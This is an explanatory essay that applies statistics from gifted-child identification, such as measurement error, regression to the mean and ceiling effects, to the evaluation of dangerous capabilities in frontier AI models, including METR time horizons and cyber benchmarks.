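# Detecting rare extreme capabilities with noisy tests: lessons from gifted identification

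## Searching for exceptional children and for dangerous AI models

Schools use gifted identification to find children whose ability is well above that of their classmates, usually to give them harder or faster work. AI developers and outside testers use dangerous-capability evaluation, a much newer practice, to find out whether a model could enable severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. In both cases, someone gives a test, sets a cutoff on the scale of ability, and makes a yes-or-no decision about one examinee. Ordinary tests are least accurate for the examinees of most interest, because most test writers aim at the middle of the range. Educational psychologists have studied this problem in children for about a century and have developed a mathematical account of how such tests go wrong.

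### How schools and talent searches decide

American states differ widely in how they identify gifted children, and many leave the method to school districts. For *2022-2023 State of the States in Gifted Education*, Hodges (2025) surveyed 48 states, the District of Columbia and the Department of Defense school system. Of the 50, 46 defined giftedness, but only 24 required districts to use specific criteria or methods. Thirty-seven did not require districts to screen every child.

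South Carolina gives every second-grader an aptitude test and an achievement test. *Identification of Gifted and Talented Students* (Austin, 2025), a memorandum from the state's education department, lists the cutoffs as percentiles, meaning the share of a reference group whom the child outscores. A child must qualify on two of three dimensions. Aptitude requires the 93rd percentile in one area (verbal, nonverbal or quantitative) or the 96th overall, and achievement requires the 94th in reading or mathematics. The third dimension, performance, is based on special tasks for younger children and school grades for older ones.

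Georgia uses different cutoffs. Under the Georgia Department of Education's *Education Program for Gifted Students*, a rule from 2012, a child in the first years of school needs to score at the 99th percentile on a test of mental ability, and an older child at the 96th, along with good achievement. Children can also qualify by meeting the criteria in three of four areas: mental ability, achievement, creativity and motivation. A nine-year-old at the 95th percentile in every area and overall would meet South Carolina's aptitude criterion but not Georgia's. Ability is continuous, with no break at the 96th percentile, and the cutoff is a policy choice about how many children to serve.

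Talent searches look for much rarer ability. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed up the ablest group in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Most of the study's more than 6,000 participants first stood out on routine school tests in seventh or eighth grade. Talent searches invited those in the top few per cent to take a test written for older students. The ablest group had scored in the top 0.01% for their age, or one child in 10,000, before they turned 13. A school report that stops at "99th percentile" does not distinguish these children from others in the top 1%.

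### How developers test a model

Developers of the most advanced models publish policies that name capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they think stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic will treat a further threshold, for AI research, as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably in part because of automation. OpenAI uses two levels, "High"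 and "Critical", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its latest models, has separate groups of biological evaluations for each.

These thresholds are not test scores. Evaluators cannot safely let a model help build a weapon, so they test it on tasks that resemble parts of the work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of several such tasks. In one, the model reads the background to a biology experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model could not have already read the answers. In another, the outside evaluator Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design checks on its own findings.

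How much a good result on such tasks matters depends on who uses the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Under that definition, the same laboratory advice can be nearly worthless to a novice who has no materials but valuable to a state programme that lacks only the advice.

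In September 2026, Anthropic judged two models to be above the lower weapons threshold and below the higher one. It made the first judgment, "with some uncertainty", in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

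The second half of each verdict is a rule-out, a conclusion from test results that a model lacks a capability or is below a threshold. Developers want rule-outs because release decisions have depended on them. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, replaced in February 2026, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed the stronger safeguards first. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

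A school identifies the few children who score above its cutoff and leaves the rest in the ordinary class, without certifying that they lack talent. A developer who relies on ruling out a dangerous capability has to certify that the model lacks it. That is harder to show, because an examinee is unlikely to do well on a difficult test without the ability, but a poor result has many possible explanations.

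### True scores, errors and missed cases

The oldest mathematical account of testing, classical test theory, starts from the fact that the same examinee gets different scores on different occasions. It splits each score in two:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, the number on the report. T is the true score, the average the examinee would get over many equivalent sittings of the test. E is the error in a given sitting. On an ability test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, a girl with a true score of 130 might get 126 one day, an error of −4, and 133 a month later, an error of +3.

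By definition, the errors average out to zero over many sittings, so anything that shifts the score in the same direction at every sitting is part of T. If the girl loses ten points each time because she reads English poorly, her true score is ten points lower, and retesting will not recover those points. "True" here means stable under a particular test and its conditions, so a true score may be a poor measure of the ability the tester cares about.

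*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies the same equation to AI benchmarks. The true score is the model's stable capability, and the error comes from prompt wording, randomness in the model's output, disagreement among graders and chance in the selection of tasks. Prompt wording behaves as error if evaluators vary the prompt, because its effects then tend to cancel. But if they use one poor prompt throughout, they get the model's true score on a badly prompted test, and may mistake it for the model's ability.

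Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. On the test above, the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 225. If true scores account for 202.5 of that and errors for 22.5, the reliability is 202.5 / 225 = 0.90. Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a school gives the same test only to children it has already selected, whose scores have a standard deviation of 8 (a variance of 64). With the same error variance of 22.5, reliability falls to about 0.65, although the test measures each child as precisely as before.

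To see what a reliability means for one examinee, testers convert it into a standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in score points:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

For the full group this gives 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of the girl's scores will fall within 9.3 points of her true score of 130, or roughly between 121 and 139. A score of 121 is near the 92nd percentile and would qualify her for few gifted programmes, while 139 is above the 99th and would qualify her for most.

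Truong and Koyejo calculate the standard error for a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a reliability of 0.90. It is 1.58 points, so a 95% interval around one model's score extends about 3.2 points either way. They warn that models closer together than this may not really differ. If anything, the warning is too mild, because both scores contain error. The difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap must reach about 4.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

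Sensitivity is the share of examinees truly above the cutoff whom the test identifies. The ones it fails to identify are missed cases. Suppose a district wants to find the top 100 of its 1,000 children. With bell-shaped scores and a very good test, of reliability 0.95, it can expect to find about 84 of them, which is a sensitivity of 0.84 and leaves about 16 missed cases. About 16 other children, whose true scores are below the cutoff, get in because measurement error raised their scores.

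A psychologist can calculate the figure of 84 because there are many children and the shape of their distribution is known. An AI developer tests only a few new models a year and has no independent list of models known to be above the threshold, so it cannot count its misses in the same way. The idea of a missed case still applies to AI, but estimating a test's sensitivity requires assumptions in place of the missing population data.

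### Two meanings of "rare"

People who worry about rare capabilities in AI models can mean two quite different things, which call for different tests.

The first is a rare examinee, a model far more capable than other models, as the one-in-10,000 child is far more capable than other children. Such a model regularly succeeds at tasks the others cannot do. Evaluators mainly need tasks hard enough to show this ability. On easy tasks the model will perform much like its competitors, and repeating those tasks will not reveal the difference.

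The second is a rare success, which a given model achieves only once in many attempts. The model itself may be ordinary. Suppose it produces a working cyberattack once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who makes 100 tries will see no successes about nine times in ten, and may well conclude that the model cannot do it. An attacker who can make 10,000 tries and recognise a working attack should expect about ten successes. The evaluator's tasks were hard enough, but the evaluator made too few attempts.

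*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formal limit for this second problem, covering harmful outputs in general. If attempts are independent and a model's rate of harmful output is low enough, finding no harmful outputs is not informative evidence of safety, even when the evaluator uses the whole budget. The measured rate also depends on the grader. A stricter grader who flags borderline outputs will record a higher rate, which can be enough to make the test informative within the same budget.

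The psychology of gifted children is very useful for finding rare examinees, but it offers little help with detecting successes that occur in only a few of one examinee's many attempts. Nobody gives a child the same problem 1,000 times, and a child who had solved it once would remember the answer, whereas a model can start afresh on every attempt.

### From child to model

The comparison between the two fields rests on a simple translation.

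| Testing children | Testing AI models |
|---|---|
| Child | Model, together with its tools and prompts |
| Test item | Task |
| Sitting | One run through the tasks |
| Cutoff | Capability threshold |
| Missed case | Model above the threshold that evaluators judge to be below it |

Part of this is established practice. Truong and Koyejo arrange benchmark results in a table with models as rows and tasks as columns, as a psychologist would with pupils and questions, and analyze it with the same statistics. Applying lessons from the search for exceptional children to the search for dangerous models is an inference, and no published work seems to have made the comparison in full.

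The comparison in the table is weakest for cutoffs. A percentile cutoff is relative, so if a state serves the top 4%, then 4% of the reference group are above the cutoff regardless of their ability. Anthropic's thresholds describe what someone could accomplish with a model's help, so every model might be above a threshold, or none. By September 2026, it was no longer unusual for Anthropic's new models to be above the lower weapons threshold, but that threshold mattered just as much as before. A percentile cutoff also corresponds to a specific score, whereas someone has to argue from task results that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold written in words.

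Three other differences between children and models affect almost every result borrowed from gifted identification. Models do not come from a stable, bell-shaped population, so calculations that assume one need a new justification. Evaluators can test a model thousands of times, but they can't do this with a child, who tires, learns and grows up. A model's performance also depends heavily on how its evaluators set it up.

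This last difference is why the table pairs the child with more than the model alone. When tasks require a model to act over many steps, Truong and Koyejo count the examinee as the model plus its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, because the scaffold accounts for a good part of the score. The score also depends on how much computing power the model can use during the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that no single score under one set of conditions fully describes what a leading model can do, and recommends that evaluators report results across a range of computing budgets. Even then, a model that stops improving as its budget grows may have reached its limit, or the test may have given it no good way to use the extra computation.

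## Chance error near a high cutoff

Test scores contain chance error even with suitable tasks, good prompts and plenty of computing power. As the cutoff rises, this error causes the same test to miss a larger share of the examinees who are truly above it.

### Sensitivity falls as the cutoff rises

To work out how many cases a test will miss, psychologists usually assume a bivariate normal model, in which true scores and observed scores each follow a bell curve and are correlated. Their correlation is the square root of the reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.90 gives observed scores that correlate with true scores at about 0.95. Sensitivity is then a ratio of two probabilities:

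sensitivity = P(true and observed scores both above the cutoff) / P(true score above the cutoff)

The cutoff is the same percentile for both kinds of score. McBee, Peters and Miller (2016), in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, report the results for a school that gives every child one test:

| Reliability | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.843 | 0.815 | 0.763 |
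| 0.90 | 0.776 | 0.738 | 0.665 |
| 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.628 | 0.530 |
| 0.70 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.428 |

McBee and colleagues regard a reliability of 0.95 as about the best a real test can achieve. A school looking for its top 1% should expect to miss nearly a quarter of them with a test that good, and more than half with a test of reliability 0.70. Schools that test only the children whom teachers nominate miss even more. Sensitivity also falls as the cutoff rises. For the one child in 10,000 whom talent searches look for, the same model gives a sensitivity of about 0.52 at a reliability of 0.90. This assumes the test measures such children as precisely as everyone else, which ordinary school tests do not.

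Part of the reason is that most people above a high cutoff are only just above it. On the ability test described earlier, which has a reliability of 0.90 and a standard error of 4.7 points, half of the children whose true scores are in the top 10% are within 5.2 points of the cutoff. For the top 1%, half are within 3.6 points, so a chance error of less than one standard error is enough to put them below it.

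The rest of the fall comes from limiting the number of places. Errors make observed scores more spread out than true scores, so the top 1% of true scores starts at about 133 but the top 1% of observed scores starts at about 135. A girl with a true score of exactly 133 needs an error of nearly two points in her favor to get in, and has about a 35% chance. At the 90th percentile, the two cutoffs are only one point apart. If the school admitted everyone who scored at least 133, it would find 77% of the children in the top 1% of true scores instead of 67%, but it would need places for 137 children in every 10,000 instead of 100.

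### The price of missing fewer

A school can go further and lower the test cutoff until it finds 95% of the children it is looking for. The bivariate normal model gives the following figures for 10,000 children, of whom 100 are truly in the top 1%. A false alarm is a child who passes but is not one of the 100.

| Reliability | Found with a cutoff of 135 | Cutoff that finds 95 | Children who pass it | False alarms |
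|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76 | 131 | 192 | 97 |
| 0.90 | 67 | 128 | 301 | 206 |
| 0.70 | 43 | 119 | 1,050 | 955 |

With a reliability of 0.90, lowering the cutoff by seven points finds 28 more of the 100 children but raises false alarms from 33 to 206. The last few children found add the most false alarms per child, since someone who scores exactly 128 has only about a 4% chance of truly being in the top 1%.

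Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the children who pass by mistake. McBee and colleagues note that a child who struggles in an after-school club loses little, while one who struggles after skipping a grade may have to go back to the old class. David Lohman, the author of a widely used ability test, told Henshon (2014), in *A Big-Picture Thinker Illuminates Identification and Ability*, that an ability test should be one of the more lenient requirements for a gifted programme. He approved of a scheme that makes the top 15–25% of local children eligible and then uses their achievements and interests to decide what to offer each child.

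AI developers make a similar choice when they decide how far below a capability threshold to begin applying stronger safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy described this safety margin as "sufficiently far away" but gave no number. The table cannot be used to calculate one, because models do not form a bell-shaped population.

An evaluator can still set a cutoff that catches a model exactly at the threshold 95% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, that cutoff is 1.64 standard errors below the threshold, regardless of what other models can do. On Truong and Koyejo's example benchmark, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points, so the cutoff would be 2.6 points below the threshold.

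This calculation requires knowing which benchmark score corresponds to the threshold, and nobody knows that when the threshold is written in words. If experts' guesses at that score ranged over 15 points, a margin of 2.6 points for chance error would cover only a small part of the uncertainty. The margin also wouldn't account for a poor prompt that lowers the score on every run.

A false alarm may lead a developer to put strong safeguards on a harmless model, which can delay its release and turn away legitimate users, such as biologists. But unlike a mistaken grade skip, the safeguards may be useful later. If the model is just below the threshold and progress continues, its successor will probably need them anyway, so much of the harm comes from adding them early.

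Evaluators of AI have another option that schools mostly lack, which is to test again and average the results. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n equivalent sittings:

reliability of the average = n × reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × reliability)

Averaging four sittings of a test with a reliability of 0.70 gives a score with a reliability of 0.90. On the figures above, that would raise sensitivity for the top 1% from 0.43 to about 0.67 with the same number of places. But rerunning the same tasks reduces only the error that changes between runs. If a model scored low because of which tasks the evaluators chose, they need to test it on new ones.

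### Why the highest scores are usually too high

Chance error also leads testers to overestimate the examinees with the highest scores. Suppose a boy scores 145 on the ability test. His true score might be 150, with bad luck on the day, or 140, with good luck. Good and bad luck are equally likely, but far more children have a true score of 140 than of 150, so most children who score 145 had good luck.

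The standard correction carries the name of Truman Kelley, a statistician who was also the lead author of the first Stanford Achievement Test:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

For the boy, this gives 0.90 × 145 + 0.10 × 100, or 140.5. The estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points, so only about one in six children who score 145 has a true score that high. The correction grows with distance from the mean, lowering a score of 110 by one point and a score of 130 by three. It is also larger when the test is less reliable. At a reliability of 0.70, the estimate for the boy would be 131.5.

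Kelley's formula and the advice to lower the cutoff serve different aims. A school has to require a score of about 137 on this test if it wants every child it admits to be more likely than not in the true top 1%, but it has to accept scores as low as 128 if it wants to find 95% of that group. Both cutoffs are statistically sound, and the choice between them depends on how the school weighs false alarms against missed cases.

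If the boy took an equivalent test the next day, his expected score would be 140.5. Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean, and it happens even if the boy hasn't changed. It can remove many children from a gifted list. With a reliability of 0.90, only about 54% of children who score in the top 1% would do so again if retested, and about 60% of those in the top 3% would score in the top 3% again.

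Real losses over longer periods are larger. Lohman and Korb (2006), in *Gifted Today but not Tomorrow*, found that most children who score in the top few percentiles in one grade lose that status within a year or two. They attribute this to chance error, to differences in how fast children develop, and to changes from grade to grade in both the test content and the group with whom publishers compare each child. This fits the calculation above, in which chance error alone would leave most of the top 3% in place on a good test.

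Practice can hide regression to the mean, which makes disbelief in it easier to understand. Lohman estimates that children usually gain 5 to 10 IQ points when they retake a nonverbal ability test, even if nobody tells them which answers were right. A boy whose first score was raised by luck could lose 4.5 points to regression, gain 6 from practice, and appear to have improved.

Regression also happens when testers switch tests. In *Identifying Gifted Children*, 13 third-graders who scored at least 130 on one IQ test averaged 136 on it, but only 117 and 108 on two others. The six who reached 130 on the second test averaged 132 on that test and 128 on the first. The only child to reach 130 on the third scored 135 on it, and 122 and 127 on the others. In each case, the children scored highest on the test used to pick them. The samples are tiny, and because the tests differ in content, the gaps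 are larger than chance error alone would produce.

*Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children* (Blanch, Escorial and Colom, 2025) followed a much larger group of 1,580 children who scored above 115 at age seven. In its statistical model, the group's average fell from 118 at seven to 112 at 16 and 108 at 21. Regression also appeared in the other direction, as those who scored above 120 at 21 had a wide range of earlier scores. We would expect this if scores at different ages are imperfectly correlated, which is a reason not to attribute the fall to bright children burning out.

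The study used different tests at different ages, so the changes in scores reflect both chance error and real development. Blanch and colleagues report that only 16% of the high-scoring group still scored high at age 16, which looks too low. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 16% of all children score above 115. If "high" still meant above 115, the early high scorers would have been no more likely than average to reach it, which does not fit their average of 112. Children who missed the later tests may account for some of the discrepancy.

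### Which average applies to a new model?

Like the boy's 145, the top score on an AI leaderboard is probably partly due to good luck. Kelley's formula could in principle correct the score, but someone first has to choose the group mean.

The average of all models tested is a poor choice because it includes many obsolete ones that are little help in judging a new model. The average of recent models is better, but while models are improving steadily, it too is out of date, and a new model should beat it without luck. The natural alternative is the trend, meaning the score expected of a leading model released in the same month as the new one if progress had continued at its previous rate.

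That leaves open whose trend to use. Claude Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an analysis by Ramez Naam, who found that the model's general capabilities were well above the trend for Anthropic's own models but not above the trend for all developers' models. In Naam's account, Anthropic had gone from trailing OpenAI to leading it narrowly. Another analyst, Ryan Greenblatt, disputes that the comparison means much. If Naam is right, the same score would be surprising given Anthropic's trend but not given the trend for all developers, and the correction from Kelley's formula would depend on which trend was used.

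Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks of hacking ability into one index. Most of them measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw in software into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

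Kelley's formula can be applied roughly to these results. The interval for Mythos Preview implies a standard error of about three months. If the true abilities of leading models vary around the trend with a standard deviation of two months, the share of variance due to real differences is 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31. The estimate for Mythos Preview then falls from seven months ahead to about two. GPT-5.5 has a narrower interval, so its estimate falls less, from three months to about two, and the two models look about equally good at hacking after the correction.

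Epoch AI judges Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and several separate tests support this. The gap was clear on two newer benchmarks where scores were not yet close to the maximum. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview often produced exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Chance errors on separate tests are unlikely to all favour the same model. Some of the early doubts arose because several of the first comparisons used a weaker, unreleased version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

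The correction hid the jump because it assumed that models stay within a couple of months of the trend. With a standard deviation of four months instead of two, the estimate would have been about four and a half months ahead. There are too few leading models to determine the right value. The formula also assumes a bell curve, which is doubtful. If most models are close to the trend but a new training method occasionally produces a large jump, then a very high score is more likely to be real than the formula implies, and evaluators should correct it by a smaller proportion than a slightly high one.

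Apparent jumps in ability still call for some caution. When companies began using Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The companies were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, so the rise may overstate the improvement in the ability to find flaws. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

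Distance from the trend is the wrong quantity to compare with a capability threshold, because a model can cross the threshold while exactly on trend or remain below it while far ahead of trend. Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph is compatible with a huge jump in practical impact, and that society's response should depend on a model's absolute ability and the direction of progress. Kelley's formula may give the better single guess at a model's ability, but a developer that would rather accept several false alarms than one missed case should be willing to act even when that guess is below the threshold.

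## Ceiling effects: when a test runs out of hard items

Ordinary school tests measure the most able children less precisely than the calculations above assume, because they have too few items that these children might get wrong. *Combatting Ceiling Effects* (Hujar, 2022) describes how item writers prepare North Carolina's end-of-grade tests. They aim for a quarter of the items to be answerable by more than 70% of pupils, half by 50–60%, and the hardest quarter by 20–30%. No item goes beyond the pupils' own grade.

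This mix suits the main purpose of the tests, which is to decide who has reached the standard for the grade. But a ten-year-old who has mastered the next year's mathematics and one who has mastered the next four years' will both get almost everything right, so their scores will barely differ. Psychologists call this loss of information a ceiling effect.

### Why precision depends on difficulty

The standard error of 4.7 points in the earlier examples was the same for every child. Item response theory, a family of models that gives the chance of success on an item from the examinee's ability and the item's difficulty, lets the error vary with ability. A common version is the two-parameter logistic model:

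P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the examinee's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An examinee whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

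The precision of the whole test at a given ability follows from these probabilities:

information = sum over all items of a²P(1 − P)

standard error = 1 / √information

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain. If a tester already expects a correct answer, getting one hardly changes the estimate.

Take a test of 100 items, all with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0:

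| Ability | Expected score out of 100 | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The standard error is ten times larger at ability 6 than at ability 0. Examinees at abilities 4 and 6 differ by less than two marks on average, although the ability gap between them is as large as the gap between examinees at 2 and 4.

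Retesting can hide the problem, because scores become steadier near the ceiling. Across repeated sittings, an examinee's score has a standard deviation of five marks at ability 0 but only half a mark at ability 6. Gaining one unit of ability adds about 23 marks at ability 0 and less than a fifth of a mark at ability 6, so a school might mistake consistent scores near the ceiling for accurate ones.

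Averaging over more items works well against chance error, but here it improves the measurement extremely slowly. A tester would need about 10,000 items of difficulty 0 to measure an examinee at ability 6 with a standard error of 0.2. A single item of difficulty 6 would provide as much information about that examinee as the 100-item test.

### What a perfect score shows

Someone with an ability of 3.5 would get all 100 items right about 5% of the time. The chance is 16% at an ability of 4, 78% at 6 and more than 99% at 10. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that an examinee's ability is above about 3.5. It sets no upper limit, because the chance of a perfect score keeps rising with ability, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. Testers can still cap the estimate by assuming that very high ability is rare, as Kelley's formula does, but the cap comes from that assumption, not the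 examinee's answers.

Julian Stanley compared the problem to measuring 12-year-olds with a five-foot stick. It is easy to pick out the children taller than the stick, but not to tell which of them are nearly seven feet tall.

The ceiling can matter well before an examinee gets everything right. In 1916 the psychologist Leta Hollingworth gave the Stanford-Binet, a new American intelligence test, to a boy known as "Child E", who was eight years and four months old. According to *Discovering highly gifted students* (Hansen, 1992), he passed everything intended for 12-year-olds and earned further credit on the items for 14-year-olds and adults. His IQ was 187. IQ was then calculated as mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so his mental age was about 15 and a half.

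Hollingworth concluded that 187 was an underestimate because the boy had found even the adult items relatively easy. She based this on how he went about answering, which the score did not record. She later gave him tests written for college students.

### Repairs that add no harder items

Harder items are expensive to write and try out, so publishers and statisticians have looked for ways to get more information from existing items.

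One way to raise a test's ceiling is to extend its norms. A publisher converts the number of correct answers into a scaled score by comparing each child with a large sample, and the conversion table usually stops at some maximum. Suppose a test has 60 items and the table gives 150 to anyone with 54 or more correct answers. Children with 54 and 60 correct answers then get the same score. Extended norms add higher scores to the table, so that 54 might still earn 150 while 60 earns 175.

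Extended norms work only if the last six items measure ability rather than luck or careful checking. The publisher also has to know how rare a score of 60 is. On average, five samples of 2,000 children would include only one child from the top one in 10,000, so the publisher must extrapolate from less exceptional children. Extended norms also can't separate two children who answered all 60 items correctly.

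Tobit regression instead treats a maximum score as meaning "at least this much" and assumes that values above the maximum follow the same curve as those below it. Suppose half the children in a gifted programme get the maximum score of 130 and 16% score below 120. If their abilities follow a bell curve, its mean must be 130 and its standard deviation about 10. The average of the recorded scores is 126, because the test counts everyone above 130 as 130. A Tobit model corrects the average to 130.

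Hujar tested the method on scores from an adaptive test that included above-grade items. She capped the scores at an artificial grade-level ceiling and checked whether a Tobit model could recover the growth visible in the full scores. The model came close under some conditions, and she found that the correction was necessary for groups of only high-ability students. The model also raised estimates of these students' growth on North Carolina's own tests, which have a real ceiling, but this is weaker evidence because there are no uncapped scores to compare the estimates with.

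Tobit regression corrects group averages and trends, so it is much more useful for judging a school or a teacher than for finding an exceptional child. In the example above, the best estimate for every child at the maximum is about 138, whether the child's true score is 131 or 155. An evaluator with one AI model at the ceiling is in an even worse position, because there is no large group of similar models whose score distribution the evaluator could use to estimate scores above the ceiling.

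### How METR computes a time horizon

AI models often reach a benchmark's ceiling within a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every answer could not honestly score much higher.

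METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, built a test with a much wider range of difficulty. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. A person can do 66 of them in seconds, for example picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 157 are mainly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take about 30 hours. The other five are machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

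Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain how METR turns results on these tasks into a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the 228 tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's value, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

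P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β determines how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

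This is close to the two-parameter logistic model, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. The main changes are that Kwa and colleagues took difficulty from human working times instead of estimating it from the models' results, and gave each model, rather than each task, its own slope. Whether human time is a good scale of difficulty is disputed, but a shortage of long tasks would cause trouble on any scale.

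METR also converts graded results into a pass or a fail, which discards information much as a conversion table with a maximum does. Kwa and colleagues tried using the full grades. They thought this got more information from the eight-hour research problems but overstated recent models' horizons, because averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a human in half of the attempts.

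### Why the intervals became so wide

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, only weeks after METR expanded it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's intervals had usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but this one extends by a factor of 2.3 downwards and 5.5 upwards.

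Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 tasks in the suite with estimated lengths over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, four of them reliably. The five it never solved provide very little evidence about the limit of its ability.

The interval is lopsided because of how METR calculates uncertainty. METR draws a new set of task families at random from those it has, allowing repeats, then draws tasks and attempts within them in the same way, and fits the curve again. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the estimated horizons form the interval. With about 80 families, any one of them is missing from more than a third of the draws. When a draw leaves out several of the long tasks that the model failed, the estimated horizon rises sharply because few failures on long tasks remain. Repeating those failures lowers the estimate, but not by much,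 because the draw still includes many of the model's successes on shorter tasks.

When METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved it to something like eight or 20 hours. METR later lowered the estimate to 12 hours after correcting a fitting mistake that had made every model's curve slightly too flat.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. In May, METR added the model to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

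The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this is not evidence that METR measured it better, since the suite has fewer tasks hard enough to test it. The upper limits of 55 and 66 hours are both far beyond the longest task, so they depend on extending the fitted curve to lengths at which METR has no results. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the horizons themselves, because a set of tasks that is unusually easy for its length raises every model's estimate.

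Near the ceiling, the estimate also starts to depend on results from easy tasks, which should hardly matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If the suite had many tasks longer than 30 hours, the model's results on them would limit this effect.

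The lengths of the hardest tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. It expects most of the longest tasks to be shorter than their labels indicate, for the same reason that the highest scores on a test are usually too high. A rough correction for such errors would shorten the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction, which is that METR leaves out failed human attempts and so makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

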